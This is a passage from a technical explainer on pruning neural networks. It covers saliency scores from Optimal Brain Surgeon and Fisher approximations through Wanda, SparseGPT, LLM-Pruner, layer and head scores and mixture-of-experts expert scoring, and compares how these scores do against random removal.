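In this form, the score is half of wₖ² times the average square of what remains of Xₖ after subtracting its best approximation by the other weights. If some combination of the other weights can affect the output exactly as weight k does on every example, nothing remains and the score is zero.

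Because H is a sum with one term per example, the inverse can also be built up one example at a time. Hassibi and Stork started from a table with a small number α on the diagonal, between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁴, and zeros elsewhere. Its inverse simply has 1/α on the diagonal. For each example they then applied a standard formula:

new H⁻¹ = H⁻¹ − (H⁻¹X)(H⁻¹X)ᵀ / (P + XᵀH⁻¹X).

One pass through the data gives the complete inverse Hessian. With n weights, each update takes on the order of n² operations, so a pass over P examples takes about Pn². Ordinary inversion would take about n³ and could fail, because the Hessian of a network with superfluous weights often has no inverse. Starting from α avoids this problem and also penalises large corrections, which helps keep the weights where the quadratic approximation is good.

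Even so, every pruning step needs another pass, and the storage grows with the square of the number of weights. Reed and Marks' network of 671 weights would need about 450,000 matrix entries, and GPT-3 would need about 3 × 10²².

### What the early experiments found

Hassibi and Stork trained a network with nine weights on XOR, a task in which the output should be on when exactly one of two inputs is on. Magnitude pruning, Optimal Brain Damage and Optimal Brain Surgeon then each deleted a different weight. After either of the first two deletions, no amount of retraining could bring the error back to zero. Optimal Brain Surgeon also corrected the remaining weights, and its network solved the task without retraining. When they repeated the test from other starting weights, the two simpler methods sometimes picked a suitable weight, but only Optimal Brain Surgeon did so every time.

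The MONK's problems are three artificial tasks that classify robots by six attributes, such as head shape and jacket colour. In the first, a robot belongs to the class if its head and body have the same shape or its jacket is red. Hassibi and Stork compared their results with the best networks from an earlier competition. Those networks had been trained with weight decay, which pushes all weights towards zero.

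| Problem | Weights in the competition network | Weights after Optimal Brain Surgeon | Test accuracy of both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MONK 1 | 58 | 14 | 100% |
| MONK 2 | 39 | 15 | 100% |
| MONK 3 | 39 | 4 | 97.2% |

These reductions are large and did not reduce accuracy, and Hassibi and Stork considered the pruned networks simple enough for existing methods to recover the logical rules from them. But the comparison included no other pruning method, so the table doesn't show how much of the reduction required the full Hessian.

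A follow-up by Hassibi, Stork and colleagues, *Optimal Brain Surgeon*, provided some evidence that the full inverse matters. They replaced it with an approximation that kept only five directions in the space of weights. On three problems, the pruned networks then had 28, 27 and 11 weights, compared with 14, 16 and 4 for the full method (the original paper reported 15 for the second problem).

Hassibi and Stork ran a larger test on NETtalk, a network that learned to pronounce English text. The original had 18,000 weights. They trained a version with 5,546, pruned it to 2,438, then retrained it and pruned it again to 1,560. The test error fell from 5,259 to 4,701, or by about 11%. They compared the final 1,560 weights with the original 18,000, but most of that difference came from starting with a smaller network. Pruning removed 72% of the 5,546 weights they started with.

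Hassibi and colleagues also compared the two curvature methods on a noisy classification task, using 1,000 training examples and a network of 64 weights. They retrained the network for 60 passes after each deletion with Optimal Brain Damage, but did not retrain it with Optimal Brain Surgeon. Test error fell steadily with Optimal Brain Surgeon until 22 weights were gone. The method began to do badly after 24 deletions, perhaps because the quadratic approximation was no longer accurate. With Optimal Brain Damage, test error changed erratically and tended to rise.

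The gap was wider on real data from a photocopier, where the network predicted control voltages. With 34 weights left, the test error was 0.012 for Optimal Brain Surgeon and 0.023 for Optimal Brain Damage, compared with 0.0124 before pruning.

Hassibi and colleagues attributed part of the difference to retraining, which they thought made the network fit the noise in its training data again. Optimal Brain Surgeon avoids this because dropping the remaining-error part of the Hessian amounts to treating the network's current outputs as the targets. These tests therefore compare two whole procedures and do not show how much better the full Hessian is at choosing weights.

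The best choice of what to remove depends on the repair for whole layers too. In *Repair Changes Which Layers to Remove*, Su, Xiang and colleagues (2026) tested about 53,000 pruned versions of four language models, with and without a linear map to replace the missing layers. Picking the layers that were best to remove without the map, then adding the map, gave a perplexity 5% to 33% higher than picking the layers with the map in place.

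### The Fisher matrix as a stand-in

A lot of later work estimates the Hessian with the empirical Fisher matrix, which requires only gradients. A network that outputs probabilities is usually trained on the loss −log p, where p is the probability it assigns to the correct answer. If g is the gradient of this loss on one example, written as a column vector, the empirical Fisher matrix is the average of ggᵀ over the examples. Its entry (i, j) is the average of gᵢgⱼ, so its diagonal entries are the average squared gradients.

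To see why first derivatives can replace second ones, take a network with a single weight. The second derivative of −log p is

(p′/p)² − p″/p,

where p′ and p″ are the first and second derivatives of p. The first term is the squared gradient. Now suppose that each possible answer turns up as often as the network predicts. The second term then averages to the sum of p″ over all answers, which is zero because the probabilities always add up to 1. So on average the second derivative equals the squared gradient.

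This argument works for answers drawn from the network's own predictions, which give the true Fisher matrix. The empirical Fisher matrix uses the labels in the data instead, and the two can differ a lot. Suppose a model has one adjustable number z and answers "yes" with probability 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which currently equals 0.9. The second derivative of the loss is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. The squared gradient is 0.01 when the label is "yes" and 0.81 when it is "no". If 90% of the labels are "yes", the average squared gradient is 0.09, which matches the second derivative. If all the labels are "yes", the average is 0.01, which is nine times too small. If the model's probability were 0.99 and all the labels were still "yes", the average would be 99 times too small.

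Kunstner, Balles and Hennig made this objection in general form in *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent* (2019). For squared error, the empirical Fisher matrix multiplies each example's contribution by the square of its remaining error. It therefore shrinks to zero as the network approaches a perfect fit to the data, while the Hessian generally does not. Before that point, the examples with the largest errors dominate, as they did in Mozer and Smolensky's squared-error scores.

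Hassibi and Stork's matrix avoids the problem because it averages products of output gradients, which don't shrink with the error. For probabilistic networks, Kunstner and colleagues pointed out a remedy, which is to draw one random label per example from the network's own predictions and use the gradients for those labels. This requires no more computation than the empirical version.

Singh and Alistarh (2020), in *WoodFisher*, were more optimistic about the empirical version. They computed both matrices for small image classifiers and found that the matrices had clearly similar visual structure, even after one pass through the training data. The matrices differed mainly in scale, which doesn't affect a ranking. The gradients for individual examples also did not vanish in the trained networks, so the objection doesn't apply to them. It still applies to a network that fits its training data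 almost perfectly.

Putting the Fisher diagonal into the Optimal Brain Damage score gives half the average of (wₖgₖ)² over the examples, where wₖ is the weight and gₖ is its gradient on one example. The product is squared for each example before averaging, so this curvature score has the same formula as Theis and colleagues' score based on squared slopes.

Some researchers leave the weight's value out of the score. For instance, *The Fragility and Dynamics of LLM Pruning-Recovery Steps* (2026) uses the average squared gradient alone as one way to score parts of a language model. This score ignores how far each weight has to move to reach zero.

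Berman, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Pruning for Neural Architectures using Fisher Information Distances*, tested the effect of this omission. They pruned two small networks on two image datasets without retraining, and averaged the accuracy over the whole range from no pruning to complete removal. The true Fisher diagonal alone did worse than magnitude in three of the four combinations of network and dataset, and about the same in the fourth. They also tested a combined score, the square root of the Fisher diagonal multiplied by the absolute value of the weight, which gives the same ranking as Optimal Brain Damage with the Fisher stand-in. It beat magnitude in three combinations, and in all four when the scores were recomputed after each step. The largest gain was for a simple network on colour photographs. With 60% of its weights removed, magnitude pruning kept half of the original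 accuracy and the combined score kept 97%.

Singh and Alistarh got a less favourable result. When they pruned ResNet-20, an image network with about 300,000 weights, in a single step, the diagonal Fisher score did worse than magnitude once more than 30% of the weights were gone. The results might disagree because Singh and Alistarh used the empirical Fisher matrix, because they did not recompute the scores during pruning, or because the networks were different.

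### Do the off-diagonal entries matter in large networks?

Hassibi and Stork found strongly non-diagonal Hessians in every problem they examined, but their networks were tiny. Singh and Alistarh brought the full method to larger ones by applying the same step-by-step inversion to the empirical Fisher matrix. A few hundred gradients were usually enough. For large networks, they divided the weights into blocks and ignored all entries between blocks, so the computation grows linearly with the number of weights instead of quadratically.

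On ResNet-20, accuracy rose steadily as the block size increased from 20 weights to 37,000, so the extra off-diagonal entries helped. Without retraining, the best version beat magnitude pruning by about 5 percentage points of accuracy with 70% of the weights removed and by about 10 points with 80% removed.

Retraining narrowed the gap considerably. Singh and Alistarh gradually pruned ResNet-50, a network with 25.5 million weights, and retrained it between steps. With 90% of the weights removed, their method reached 75.21% accuracy and magnitude pruning reached 75.15%. With 98% removed, the accuracies were 65.55% and 64.28%. When there is enough compute to retrain, second derivatives seem to add little until the pruning is extreme.

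For language models, *Sensitivity Meets Sparsity* (2025) reports that the Hessian's diagonal entries are orders of magnitude larger than the rest. The measurement used an approximate Hessian for 100 randomly chosen weights per layer of LLaMA3-8B, a model with 8 billion weights. This is weaker support for a diagonal approximation than it looks, because such a small random sample contains few pairs of weights that feed the same unit and could easily miss groups of closely coupled weights.

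Small off-diagonal entries can also add up. *CoCurve* (2026) notes that, in the second-order approximation, the error of a diagonal score is exactly the sum of the off-diagonal terms among the removed parts. Suppose 1,000 equal weights are removed and each off-diagonal entry is a thousandth the size of a diagonal one. There are 499,500 pairs, so the off-diagonal terms total about as much as the diagonal terms if the entries all have the same sign, but largely cancel if the signs are mixed.

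In *Towards Quantifying the Hessian Structure of Neural Networks*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) give a theoretical reason to expect something between the two extremes. They analysed simple networks with random weights and found that the Hessian becomes closer to block-diagonal as the number of possible answers grows, with large entries inside blocks of weights and small ones between them. Language models choose among tens of thousands of tokens or more, so the researchers suggest that the result may apply to them. If it does, it supports ignoring the entries between blocks, but not those inside them. Pruning methods for the largest models make a similar compromise. SparseGPT, for example, applies Optimal Brain Surgeon's approach one layer at a time.

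## How are scores computed for models with billions of weights?

At 2 bytes per entry, the full Hessian of GPT-3 would take up about 60 billion terabytes. Even gradients need a lot of memory at this scale, and retraining after every round of pruning costs too much for most users. Many methods developed since 2023 therefore use layer-wise reconstruction, which needs no gradients. They run calibration text through the model and work on one layer at a time, removing weights so that the layer's output on that text changes as little as possible.

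### Why the layer-wise error is exactly quadratic

Consider one unit, before its non-linear function. Let w be the row of its incoming weights, and let X be the table of the layer's inputs, with one row per input and one column per token of calibration text. Leaving out the bias, which pruning does not change, the unit's totals on all the tokens are wX. If the weights change by δw, the totals change by δwX. The squared error, summed over the tokens, is

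‖δwX‖² = δw XXᵀ δwᵀ.

This formula is exact, unlike the expansion behind Optimal Brain Damage. The layer-wise error is quadratic in the weights, so it has no higher-order terms. Its gradient is zero at the unpruned weights because the error is zero there and never negative. Its Hessian is 2XXᵀ, where entry (j, k) is twice the sum over tokens of input j times input k.

All units in a layer receive the same inputs, so they share one Hessian, and changing one unit's weights doesn't affect another unit's weighted sums. GPT-3's attention layers have 12,288 inputs, so each Hessian is a 12,288 by 12,288 table with about 151 million entries, which is small enough to fit on a single graphics processor.

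The drawback is that the layer-wise error can misjudge the effect on the network's error, because it treats all changes in a layer's output alike, although later layers may amplify some and suppress others.

### Wanda: removing one weight and leaving the rest

Suppose that one weight goes to zero and all the others stay as they are. On each token, the unit's total changes by the weight times its input. Squaring these changes and adding them up gives

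wᵢⱼ² ‖Xⱼ‖²,

where wᵢⱼ is the weight from input j to unit i. The norm ‖Xⱼ‖ is the square root of the sum of input j's squared values over all the tokens. This is the Optimal Brain Damage score for the layer-wise error. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, used its square root, |wᵢⱼ| × ‖Xⱼ‖, which gives the same ranking. They called the method Wanda, for weights and activations.

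For example, take a unit with two inputs and a calibration text of two tokens.

| Weight | Its input on token 1 | Its input on token 2 | Norm of the input | Wanda score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 10 |
| 1 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 5 |

The unit's totals are 10 and 11. Magnitude pruning deletes the first weight because it is smaller, so the totals fall to 4 and 3, for a squared error of 6² + 8² = 100. Wanda deletes the second weight, so the totals fall to 6 and 8, for a squared error of 4² + 3² = 25.

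Sun and colleagues cite earlier work which found that, in language models with more than about 6 billion weights, a few of the features a layer takes as input are around 100 times larger than typical ones. A weight of 0.01 on such a feature can matter as much as a weight of 1 on a typical feature. This probably explains much of why magnitude pruning fails on these models.

Wanda compares each weight only with the others entering the same unit, and removes the same share from every unit. When Sun and colleagues removed half the weights of LLaMA-7B this way, perplexity was 7.26, compared with 7.95 when they ranked all the weights in each layer together. They did not see the same benefit in image classifiers. If the weights being compared all share one input instead, that input's norm scales every score equally, so Wanda reduces to magnitude pruning.

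The method takes a single forward pass and ignores any relation between inputs.

### SparseGPT: letting the other weights adjust

In the example above, both inputs are positive on both tokens, so a larger first weight could make up for part of the second. Applying Optimal Brain Surgeon to the layer-wise error gives the score

wᵢⱼ² / [(XXᵀ)⁻¹]ⱼⱼ,

which is 7.84 for the first weight and 1.96 for the second. Deleting the second weight and applying the correction raises the first from 0.2 to 0.296. The totals become 8.88 and 11.84, and the squared error is 1.96 instead of 25.

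This formula is exact for a single deletion, but further deletions require much more computation. Each unit soon loses a different set of weights, so each needs the inverse of a different table. A layer with d inputs and d units then requires d inversions of about d³ operations each, or about d⁴ operations in total.

*SparseGPT* (Frantar and Alistarh, 2023) avoids this by going through the inputs in a fixed order. When the algorithm deletes a weight, it adjusts only the same unit's weights on later inputs. At every step, the adjustable weights therefore belong to the same inputs for all units, so the units can share one inverse. Updating that inverse from one input to the next takes little computation. The total falls to about d³ operations, roughly 12,000 times fewer for GPT-3's attention layers. The correction is weaker than in the full method because weights on earlier inputs can't compensate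 for later deletions.

SparseGPT chooses which weights to delete in blocks of 128 inputs, and applies the corrections for each block before choosing in the next, so later choices take earlier corrections into account. Choosing for one input at a time would force every input, including the few very large ones, to lose the same share of its weights. It would also rank those weights by magnitude alone, because the score's denominator is the same for all weights on one input.

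Frantar and Alistarh used SparseGPT to prune models with 175 billion weights in about four hours on one graphics processor, with 128 calibration passages of 2,048 tokens each. Sun and colleagues computed Wanda's scores for LLaMA-7B in 0.54 seconds, compared with 203 seconds for SparseGPT's, not counting the forward pass that both require. Wanda also worked almost as well with one calibration passage as with 128, probably because its norms are easier to estimate than SparseGPT's matrix inverse. Sun and colleagues found that correcting the remaining weights barely helped Wanda at 50% sparsity but helped a lot at 70%.

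Newer methods still build on both. *Thanos* (2025) prunes weights in blocks, and *SpenseGPT* (2026) uses SparseGPT's score and corrections in models that mix sparse and dense computation.

### LLM-Pruner: groups of dependent weights

Removing a part larger than a single weight usually deletes weights from several matrices. In LLaMA, a feed-forward unit has incoming weights in two matrices and outgoing weights in a third, and an attention head has weights in four. Deleting the weights from only some of these matrices would leave their dimensions mismatched.

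*LLM-Pruner* (Ma, Fang and Wang, 2023) finds these groups automatically. Its algorithm starts with one unit and repeatedly adds any unit whose only input comes from the group or whose only output goes to it, until there are none left to add. It does this with every unit as a starting point.

To score a group, LLM-Pruner takes the absolute value of weight times gradient for each weight, optionally with a curvature term based on squared gradients. It then takes the sum, product or maximum of these values, or uses only the last structure in the group, since deleting that one erases everything the group computed.

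In a fully trained model, the gradient averaged over the training data should be close to zero. Ma and colleagues argued that this doesn't apply to calibration text from outside the training data. But they used only ten passages of 128 tokens, and a sample that small would probably give sizeable gradients even if it came from the training data. The scores must therefore depend partly on which passages are sampled.

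They also tried summing the signed products within each structure before taking the absolute value. This is a better first-order estimate of the effect of removing the whole structure, because opposing effects cancel. Yet with 20% of LLaMA-7B removed, it gave a perplexity of 22.28, compared with 19.09 when they took absolute values first.

*TriSP* describes a successor called LoRAPrune, which avoids storing a gradient for every weight by using gradients from adapters, small tables of extra weights that people train while leaving the original model fixed. This allowed LoRAPrune to prune a model with 65 billion weights on one graphics processor. LLM-Pruner scores each group separately, so its scores don't account for how removing one group changes the importance of another.

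### Activation scores for heads and feed-forward units

The layer-wise error also works for larger parts. *Correlation-Aware Structured Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) treats heads and feed-forward units as the same problem, because the outputs of both pass through one more table of weights before they reach the transformer's stream. If unit j's output is Xⱼ and its outgoing weights are wᵢⱼ, removing it changes the layer's output by a squared error of

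‖Xⱼ‖² × Σᵢ wᵢⱼ².

This is the sum of the squared Wanda scores of the unit's outgoing weights.

Some scores use only the activations. In *Compact Language Models via Pruning and Knowledge Distillation*, Muralidharan, Sreenivas and colleagues (2024) scored each head by the size of its output and each feed-forward unit by its activation, over 1,024 calibration samples. They used only forward passes, to avoid the extra computation that gradients require. Their score ignores a unit's outgoing weights, so a very active unit ranks high even if those weights are close to zero. After pruning, they retrained the model to imitate the original, which may make up for some bad pruning choices. *Bielik-Minitron-7B* (2026) describes a Polish language model made with the same combination of pruning and imitation.

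An, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Fluctuation-based Adaptive Structured Pruning for Large Language Models*, asked how well a constant could replace a unit. Their method, FLAP, removes the unit and adds its average contribution to the next bias, as Evci did earlier. Only the variation around the average is then lost, so the score is

variance of Xⱼ × Σᵢ wᵢⱼ².

Suppose two units have the same outgoing weights. On two tokens, the first unit outputs 4.9 and 5.1, and the second outputs −1 and 1. The sums of squares are 50.02 and 2, so the previous formula would remove the second unit. FLAP subtracts each unit's average output before squaring, which gives sums of 0.02 and 2, so it would remove the first.

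FLAP computes its scores in one forward pass. Because typical scores differ greatly between layers, it subtracts each layer's average score and divides by the layer's standard deviation before ranking all the units together. This also erases any real difference in average importance between layers. The scores don't account for correlations between units, so they can't be used to predict how the errors from removing several units will add up or cancel.

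*SlimLLM* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2025) scores a head by the correlation between the attention layer's outputs with and without it. The higher the correlation, the less important the head. Correlation ignores a uniform change in the output's size, but SlimLLM can correct such a change after pruning, when it fits a multiplier and a constant to each output dimension. It also tries swapping each removed head for each remaining one, and keeps a swap if the correlation improves. This partly corrects for scoring the heads separately.

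SlimLLM finds the directions in which a feed-forward layer's output varies most, and raises the scores of units whose outgoing weights point in those directions. Its formula never counts one direction more than twice as much as another. Large variation in a direction also doesn't guarantee that later layers use the information.

These methods remain common points of comparison. *CoCurve* tested against a version of Wanda for whole units, FLAP, LLM-Pruner and SlimLLM in 2026.

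### Cosine similarity for whole layers

If a layer's output x + f(x) is nearly the same as its input x, the layer seems dispensable. *ShortGPT* (2024) turned this idea into a score called Block Influence:

1 − average cosine similarity between the layer's input and output.

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. If x is (10, 0) and the layer adds (0, 1), the similarity is 0.995 and the score is 0.005. If the layer adds (10, 0) instead, the score is 0, although the vector has doubled in length. Transformers usually rescale the stream before each layer reads it, which is a reason to ignore length. But a longer vector makes later layers' additions relatively smaller.

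More seriously, the score ignores how later layers use the change. In *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity*, Hinostroza, Toro Icarte and colleagues (2026) proved that the layer with the lowest score can be essential. For any positive number ε and any set of distinct labelled examples, they constructed a transformer that answers every example correctly and whose lowest-scoring layer has a score of ε. Removing that layer makes every answer wrong. The layer makes a tiny change that later layers amplify. Other layers score higher because they make large changes in dimensions that don't affect the answer.

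This proves that the failure is possible but doesn't show that it is common. Still, cosine scores save less work than the other scores do. One forward pass over the calibration data gives all the cosine scores, but a model has few enough layers that we can also measure each one's importance directly. Muralidharan and colleagues used both cosine scores and direct measurement, with perplexity as the direct measure.

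### The attention-sink score for heads

For each token, an attention head distributes a total weight of 1 over that token and the ones before it. The weights can't all be zero, so when no token is relevant, many heads put most of the weight on the marker that opens the sequence. Researchers call this marker an attention sink.

Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models*, scored each head by the average attention this marker receives from all positions, and removed the highest-scoring heads first. The marker has no meaning and is the same in every text, so they reasoned that a head that attends mostly to it adds almost the same vector each time. The score needs only the attention weights from ordinary forward passes.

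They then removed heads one at a time from three models and measured accuracy on multiple-choice exam questions. Removing high-scoring heads generally made little difference, while removing low-scoring heads had more varied effects and sometimes lowered accuracy. A high score was therefore decent evidence that a head could be removed by itself, but a low score was not good evidence that a head mattered. High scores were less reliable in early layers, where removing some high-scoring heads from Llama-3.1-8B reduced accuracy.

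Averaging over tokens can hide a head's rare but important work. A head scores 0.99 if it puts all its attention on the marker for 99 of 100 tokens and none on it for the remaining token, even if its output for that token is crucial. The score also doesn't measure the size of the vector the head adds. If that vector is large and constant, setting it to zero could do damage that FLAP's bias would avoid.

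### Scores for experts

Many recent language models use mixture of experts. Each of their large layers contains many feed-forward networks, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token. The layer multiplies each chosen expert's output by a router weight and adds up the results. Using only a few experts per token saves computation, but the model still has to keep all of them in memory. Removing whole experts reduces memory use, while the number used per token usually stays the same.

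Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How to Score Experts for One-Shot MoE Expert Pruning*, showed that the common scores combine three quantities: how many tokens the router sends to an expert, the router weights for those tokens, and the size of the expert's output. Suppose expert A receives 1,000 tokens, each with a router weight of 0.1 and an output of size 1, and expert B receives 50 tokens, each with a router weight of 0.5 and an output of size 4.

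| Score | Formula, over the tokens sent to the expert | Expert A | Expert B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Frequency | Number of tokens | 1,000 | 50 |
| SEER | Sum of router weights | 100 | 25 |
| Expert Activation Norm | Sum of output sizes | 1,000 | 200 |
| REAP | Average of router weight × output size | 0.1 | 2 |
| Mean Activation Norm | Average output size | 1 | 4 |

The first three scores favour A and the last two favour B. The sum of router weight times output size is 100 for both, so by this measure they contribute equally to the layer's output on the calibration text.

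Lasby, Lazarevich and colleagues (2025), in *REAP the Experts*, used the average so that an expert wouldn't rank low just because the router seldom chose it. The average doesn't measure total damage on the calibration text, but it may protect experts needed for rare tasks. Liu and colleagues found that selection frequency was the main reason rankings changed with the calibration text. They recommend averages without router weights for general use, and scores that include frequency and router weights when pruning for a particular task.

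All these formulas ignore that after an expert is removed, the router chooses a replacement and adjusts the other router weights. If the replacement gives nearly the same output, the damage can be small even though the removed expert scored high. Liu and colleagues simulated this rerouting for each expert separately in four models. They compared the experts they would prune based on the simulation with those ranked lowest by the sum of router weight times output size. The overlap was mostly around 95% or higher, and never much below 85%. This supports ignoring the replacement when only one expert is removed. But if half the experts are removed together, many of the replacements will be missing too. *Higher-order pruning of experts in mixture-of-experts language models* (2026) objects more generally that frequency and REAP score each expert independently.

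Newer scores use more information about each expert or score parts smaller than an expert. *TENP* (2026) multiplies an expert's router weight by its output size and by one minus the cosine similarity between its input and output. The last factor lowers the score of an expert that merely copies its input, even if its output is large. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) scores individual units and ranks them across all the experts in a layer, so some experts can lose many more units than others.

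REAP is among the scores in practical use. With it, Lasby and colleagues removed half the experts from two large models, Qwen3-Coder-480B and Kimi-K2, and the models lost at most about 2% of their accuracy at writing code. *UMoE* (2026) uses REAP by default to select experts for further training in a particular field, although frequency was competitive in its tests. *Prune, Don't Merge* (2026) applied REAP to multilingual production tasks through llm-compressor, a public software library. The library's version computes each layer's scores after pruning the layers before it, so the scores reflect the inputs the layer will receive in the pruned model.

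## Which scores rank components best?

No score is best in every comparison. Right after pruning, some scores do much better than others, and several do worse than choosing at random. Retraining removes most of these differences unless a large part of the network has been pruned.

Researchers test scores in three ways. They can remove each component alone, measure the damage, and check whether the score ranks the components by how much damage their removal did. They can use each score to prune a copy of the same network to the same size, and compare the copies immediately. Or they can retrain all the copies in the same way before comparing them.

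These tests can disagree. A score may rank single removals perfectly and still pick a bad set, because the damage from removing a set isn't always the sum of the damage from removing each component alone. It may also make many ranking mistakes that don't matter. If we remove 10 of 100 components, the order of the other 90 doesn't affect the result. Retraining may also repair some kinds of damage more easily than others.

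### Random removal as a baseline

Suppose a method uses a saliency score to choose which 20% of a network's units to remove, and accuracy falls by 2 points. If removing a random 20% also lowers accuracy by 2 points, the network had redundant units and the score did no better than random selection. Comparing the pruned network only with the unpruned one can't reveal this.

Blalock, Gonzalez Ortiz and colleagues (2020), in *What is the State of Neural Network Pruning?*, reviewed 81 papers and found that many methods beat random removal when they prune a lot, but not always when they prune a little. We would expect this if a network has many redundant parts, because almost any small removal would then be harmless.

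*Efficient LLMs with AMP* (2025) tested its score by also removing the highest-scoring components first. On LLaMA-2 7B, this did worse than random removal, which in turn did worse than removing the lowest-scoring components first, so the score contained information about which components the model needed. *Exploring the Limits of Pruning* (2026) also found that choosing units by their activations beat random removal in every model and at every pruning level tested. However, it used only two random draws, so one unusual draw could have shifted the random baseline considerably.

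### Do the scores match measured damage?

Hinostroza and colleagues proved that the layer with the lowest cosine score can be essential, and they also tested these scores in real models. They removed each of the 28 middle layers of Pythia, Mistral and OLMo individually and measured the change in accuracy on ten datasets. A good score should have a correlation close to −1 with this change, because removing a higher-scoring layer should lower accuracy more. The correlations were −0.46 for Pythia, −0.23 for Mistral and −0.15 for OLMo.

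The cosine score gave a layer a substantially wrong rank in 53.6% of cases. It missed the exact rank in 93.8% of cases, but this figure is less informative because the exact rank among 28 layers is hard to get right, and a random ranking would miss it 96.4% of the time. The experiment left out the first two and last two layers, which are easy to recognise as important, so the correlation over all layers would probably be stronger.

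Layer 16 of OLMo behaves much like the layer in the proof. It changes its input very little, but removing it reduced accuracy by 66% on average, and to the level of guessing on a set of difficult science questions. Hinostroza and colleagues think later layers amplify its small change.

The measured damage also depended heavily on the task. Removing OLMo's layer 14 reduced accuracy by about 41% on mathematical instructions and about 1% on coding instructions. Removing Mistral's layer 23 raised accuracy by about 25% on mathematical instructions and lowered it by about 6% on coding instructions. No fixed ranking could match the damage on every task, and cosine scores did not reflect most of the variation because they were much more similar across datasets.

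Gradient-based scores have followed measured damage well, both in Segee and Carter's early test (1991) and in Molchanov and colleagues' image networks.

A newer score, from Wang (2026) in *Spectral structural distortion reveals redundant neurons in neural networks*, uses the relations between units. Wang built two graphs for each layer, both connecting units that respond similarly to the same inputs. One graph uses the units' totals before the non-linear function, and the other uses their outputs after it. A unit scores high if its connections contribute strongly to the main differences between the two graphs.

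To test the score, Wang removed small groups of units from LeNet-5, a small digit recogniser, without retraining. Removing high-scoring groups reduced accuracy by 0.719 percentage points more than removing low-scoring groups. The difference was highly statistically significant, but that only shows that the score is somewhat related to accuracy loss. The test did not include magnitude or gradient scores, so it doesn't show that the graphs add anything to these simpler methods.

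For very small components, measured damage may be too noisy to serve as a reference. *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* (Mishra, 2026) measured how much a language model's loss on its own written reasoning increased when units were removed from the model, which had 1.5 billion weights. The median effect of removing one unit was 0.000024, less than the change of about 0.0001 caused by a disturbance the size of a rounding error.

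Mishra then ranked the units separately on two halves of the calibration data. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.059 for single units, 0.367 for groups of 30 and 0.781 for groups of 100. Summing the single-unit measurements didn't give a usable estimate for a group either. The sums implied that removing any of the 50 groups tested would reduce the loss, but removal increased it for 90% of them. A score for single units may still be right if it disagrees with measurements like these. Attention heads are much larger, and their effects were big enough to measure.

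### Which scores work best right after pruning?

Hinostroza and colleagues also used several scores to remove 25% of LLaMA-3-8B, mostly by deleting layers, without retraining. They recomputed the scores after each removal, using a mixture of training questions from eight benchmarks. The table shows the average accuracy on the benchmarks' test questions.

| Score | Average accuracy |
| --- | --- |
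| None (original model) | 70.0% |
| Measured loss of accuracy | 65.0% |
| Cosine similarity | 60.1% |
| Taylor estimate | 56.1% |
| Measured rise in perplexity | 47.1% |

Cosine similarity came second here, despite its weak correlations with measured damage. Measured perplexity came last, although it measures damage directly and cosine similarity only roughly approximates it. Perplexity depends on how well the model predicts all the text, and a layer that helps with this may not help it choose the right answer. Measured accuracy had the advantage of using the same kind of questions as the final test.

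Pruning by measured accuracy also took longer, at 4.6 hours on average on one graphics processor, compared with less than nine minutes for cosine similarity.

*CoCurve* (2026) compares existing scores for parts smaller than a layer. A later section covers the paper's own method, which scores joint removals. Every method tested removed attention heads and groups of feed-forward units to reach the same total size, with the same restrictions on what it could remove from each layer. No method changed the remaining weights. The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with 30% of its prunable weights removed. The task score is the average over 12 tasks.

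| Method | Perplexity | Average task score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (original model) | 6.4 | 65.2 |
| LLM-Pruner | 26.6 | 48.0 |
| Random | 52.9 | 39.0 |
| Wanda-sp | 61.2 | 40.3 |
| SlimLLM | 78.2 | 41.8 |
| FLAP | 79.4 | 39.7 |
| SlimGPT | 196.8 | 38.4 |
| Magnitude | 324.5 | 35.2 |

Wanda-sp applies Wanda to whole units, and SlimGPT applies the ideas of Optimal Brain Surgeon to heads and units. Only LLM-Pruner had a lower perplexity than random removal. It also had by far the best task score, 9 points above random. Wanda-sp, FLAP and SlimLLM beat random by 0.7 to 2.8 points on the tasks, and magnitude pruning scored almost 4 points below random.

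A score that is systematically too low in one layer can do worse than random removal, which spreads the damage fairly evenly. This may partly explain the results here. LLM-Pruner probably did well because its gradients come from the whole network's error, so they reflect how later layers use a component's output.

The comparison is not entirely fair to every method. SlimGPT's scores are meant for pruning in which the remaining weights are adjusted to compensate, as in Optimal Brain Surgeon, but the rules didn't allow this. FLAP may also have been at a disadvantage, since it normally corrects the biases. The results also come from a paper proposing a competing method.

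LLM-Pruner did not have the same large lead on Mistral-Small-24B, a model three times as large. With 20% removed, random removal gave a perplexity of 8.7, while the six existing saliency scores gave between 14.6 and 33.6. LLM-Pruner and SlimLLM still had better task scores than random removal, at 59.2 compared with 57.7, but the other four did worse. With 30% removed, SlimLLM had the best task score of the existing methods, 51.7, followed by LLM-Pruner at 48.6 and random removal at 47.8.

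I would choose LLM-Pruner's score for heads and units if retraining were impossible, but I don't expect it to be the best on every model. For whole layers, measuring accuracy directly seems best when the intended tasks are known.

### The choice of calibration data

The advantage of measured accuracy depends on having suitable calibration data. When Hinostroza and colleagues used only C4, which is ordinary web text, to choose which parts of LLaMA-3-8B to remove, average accuracy fell from 65.0% to 50.2%. Using only one set of easy science questions gave 63.2%. Cosine similarity gave about 60% whatever the calibration data. A less accurate score may therefore be safer when nobody knows what the model will be used for.

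*The Fragility and Dynamics of LLM Pruning-Recovery Steps* also found that when the target task was school mathematics, text from that task was the best guide to what to remove.

The choice of tokens used to measure the error matters even within one text. Mishra pruned attention heads from models that write out their reasoning before answering a mathematics problem. Loss on the final answer is a poor basis for scoring these heads, because the reasoning usually states the answer already and the model only has to copy it. That loss is then close to zero, and removing most heads hardly changes it.

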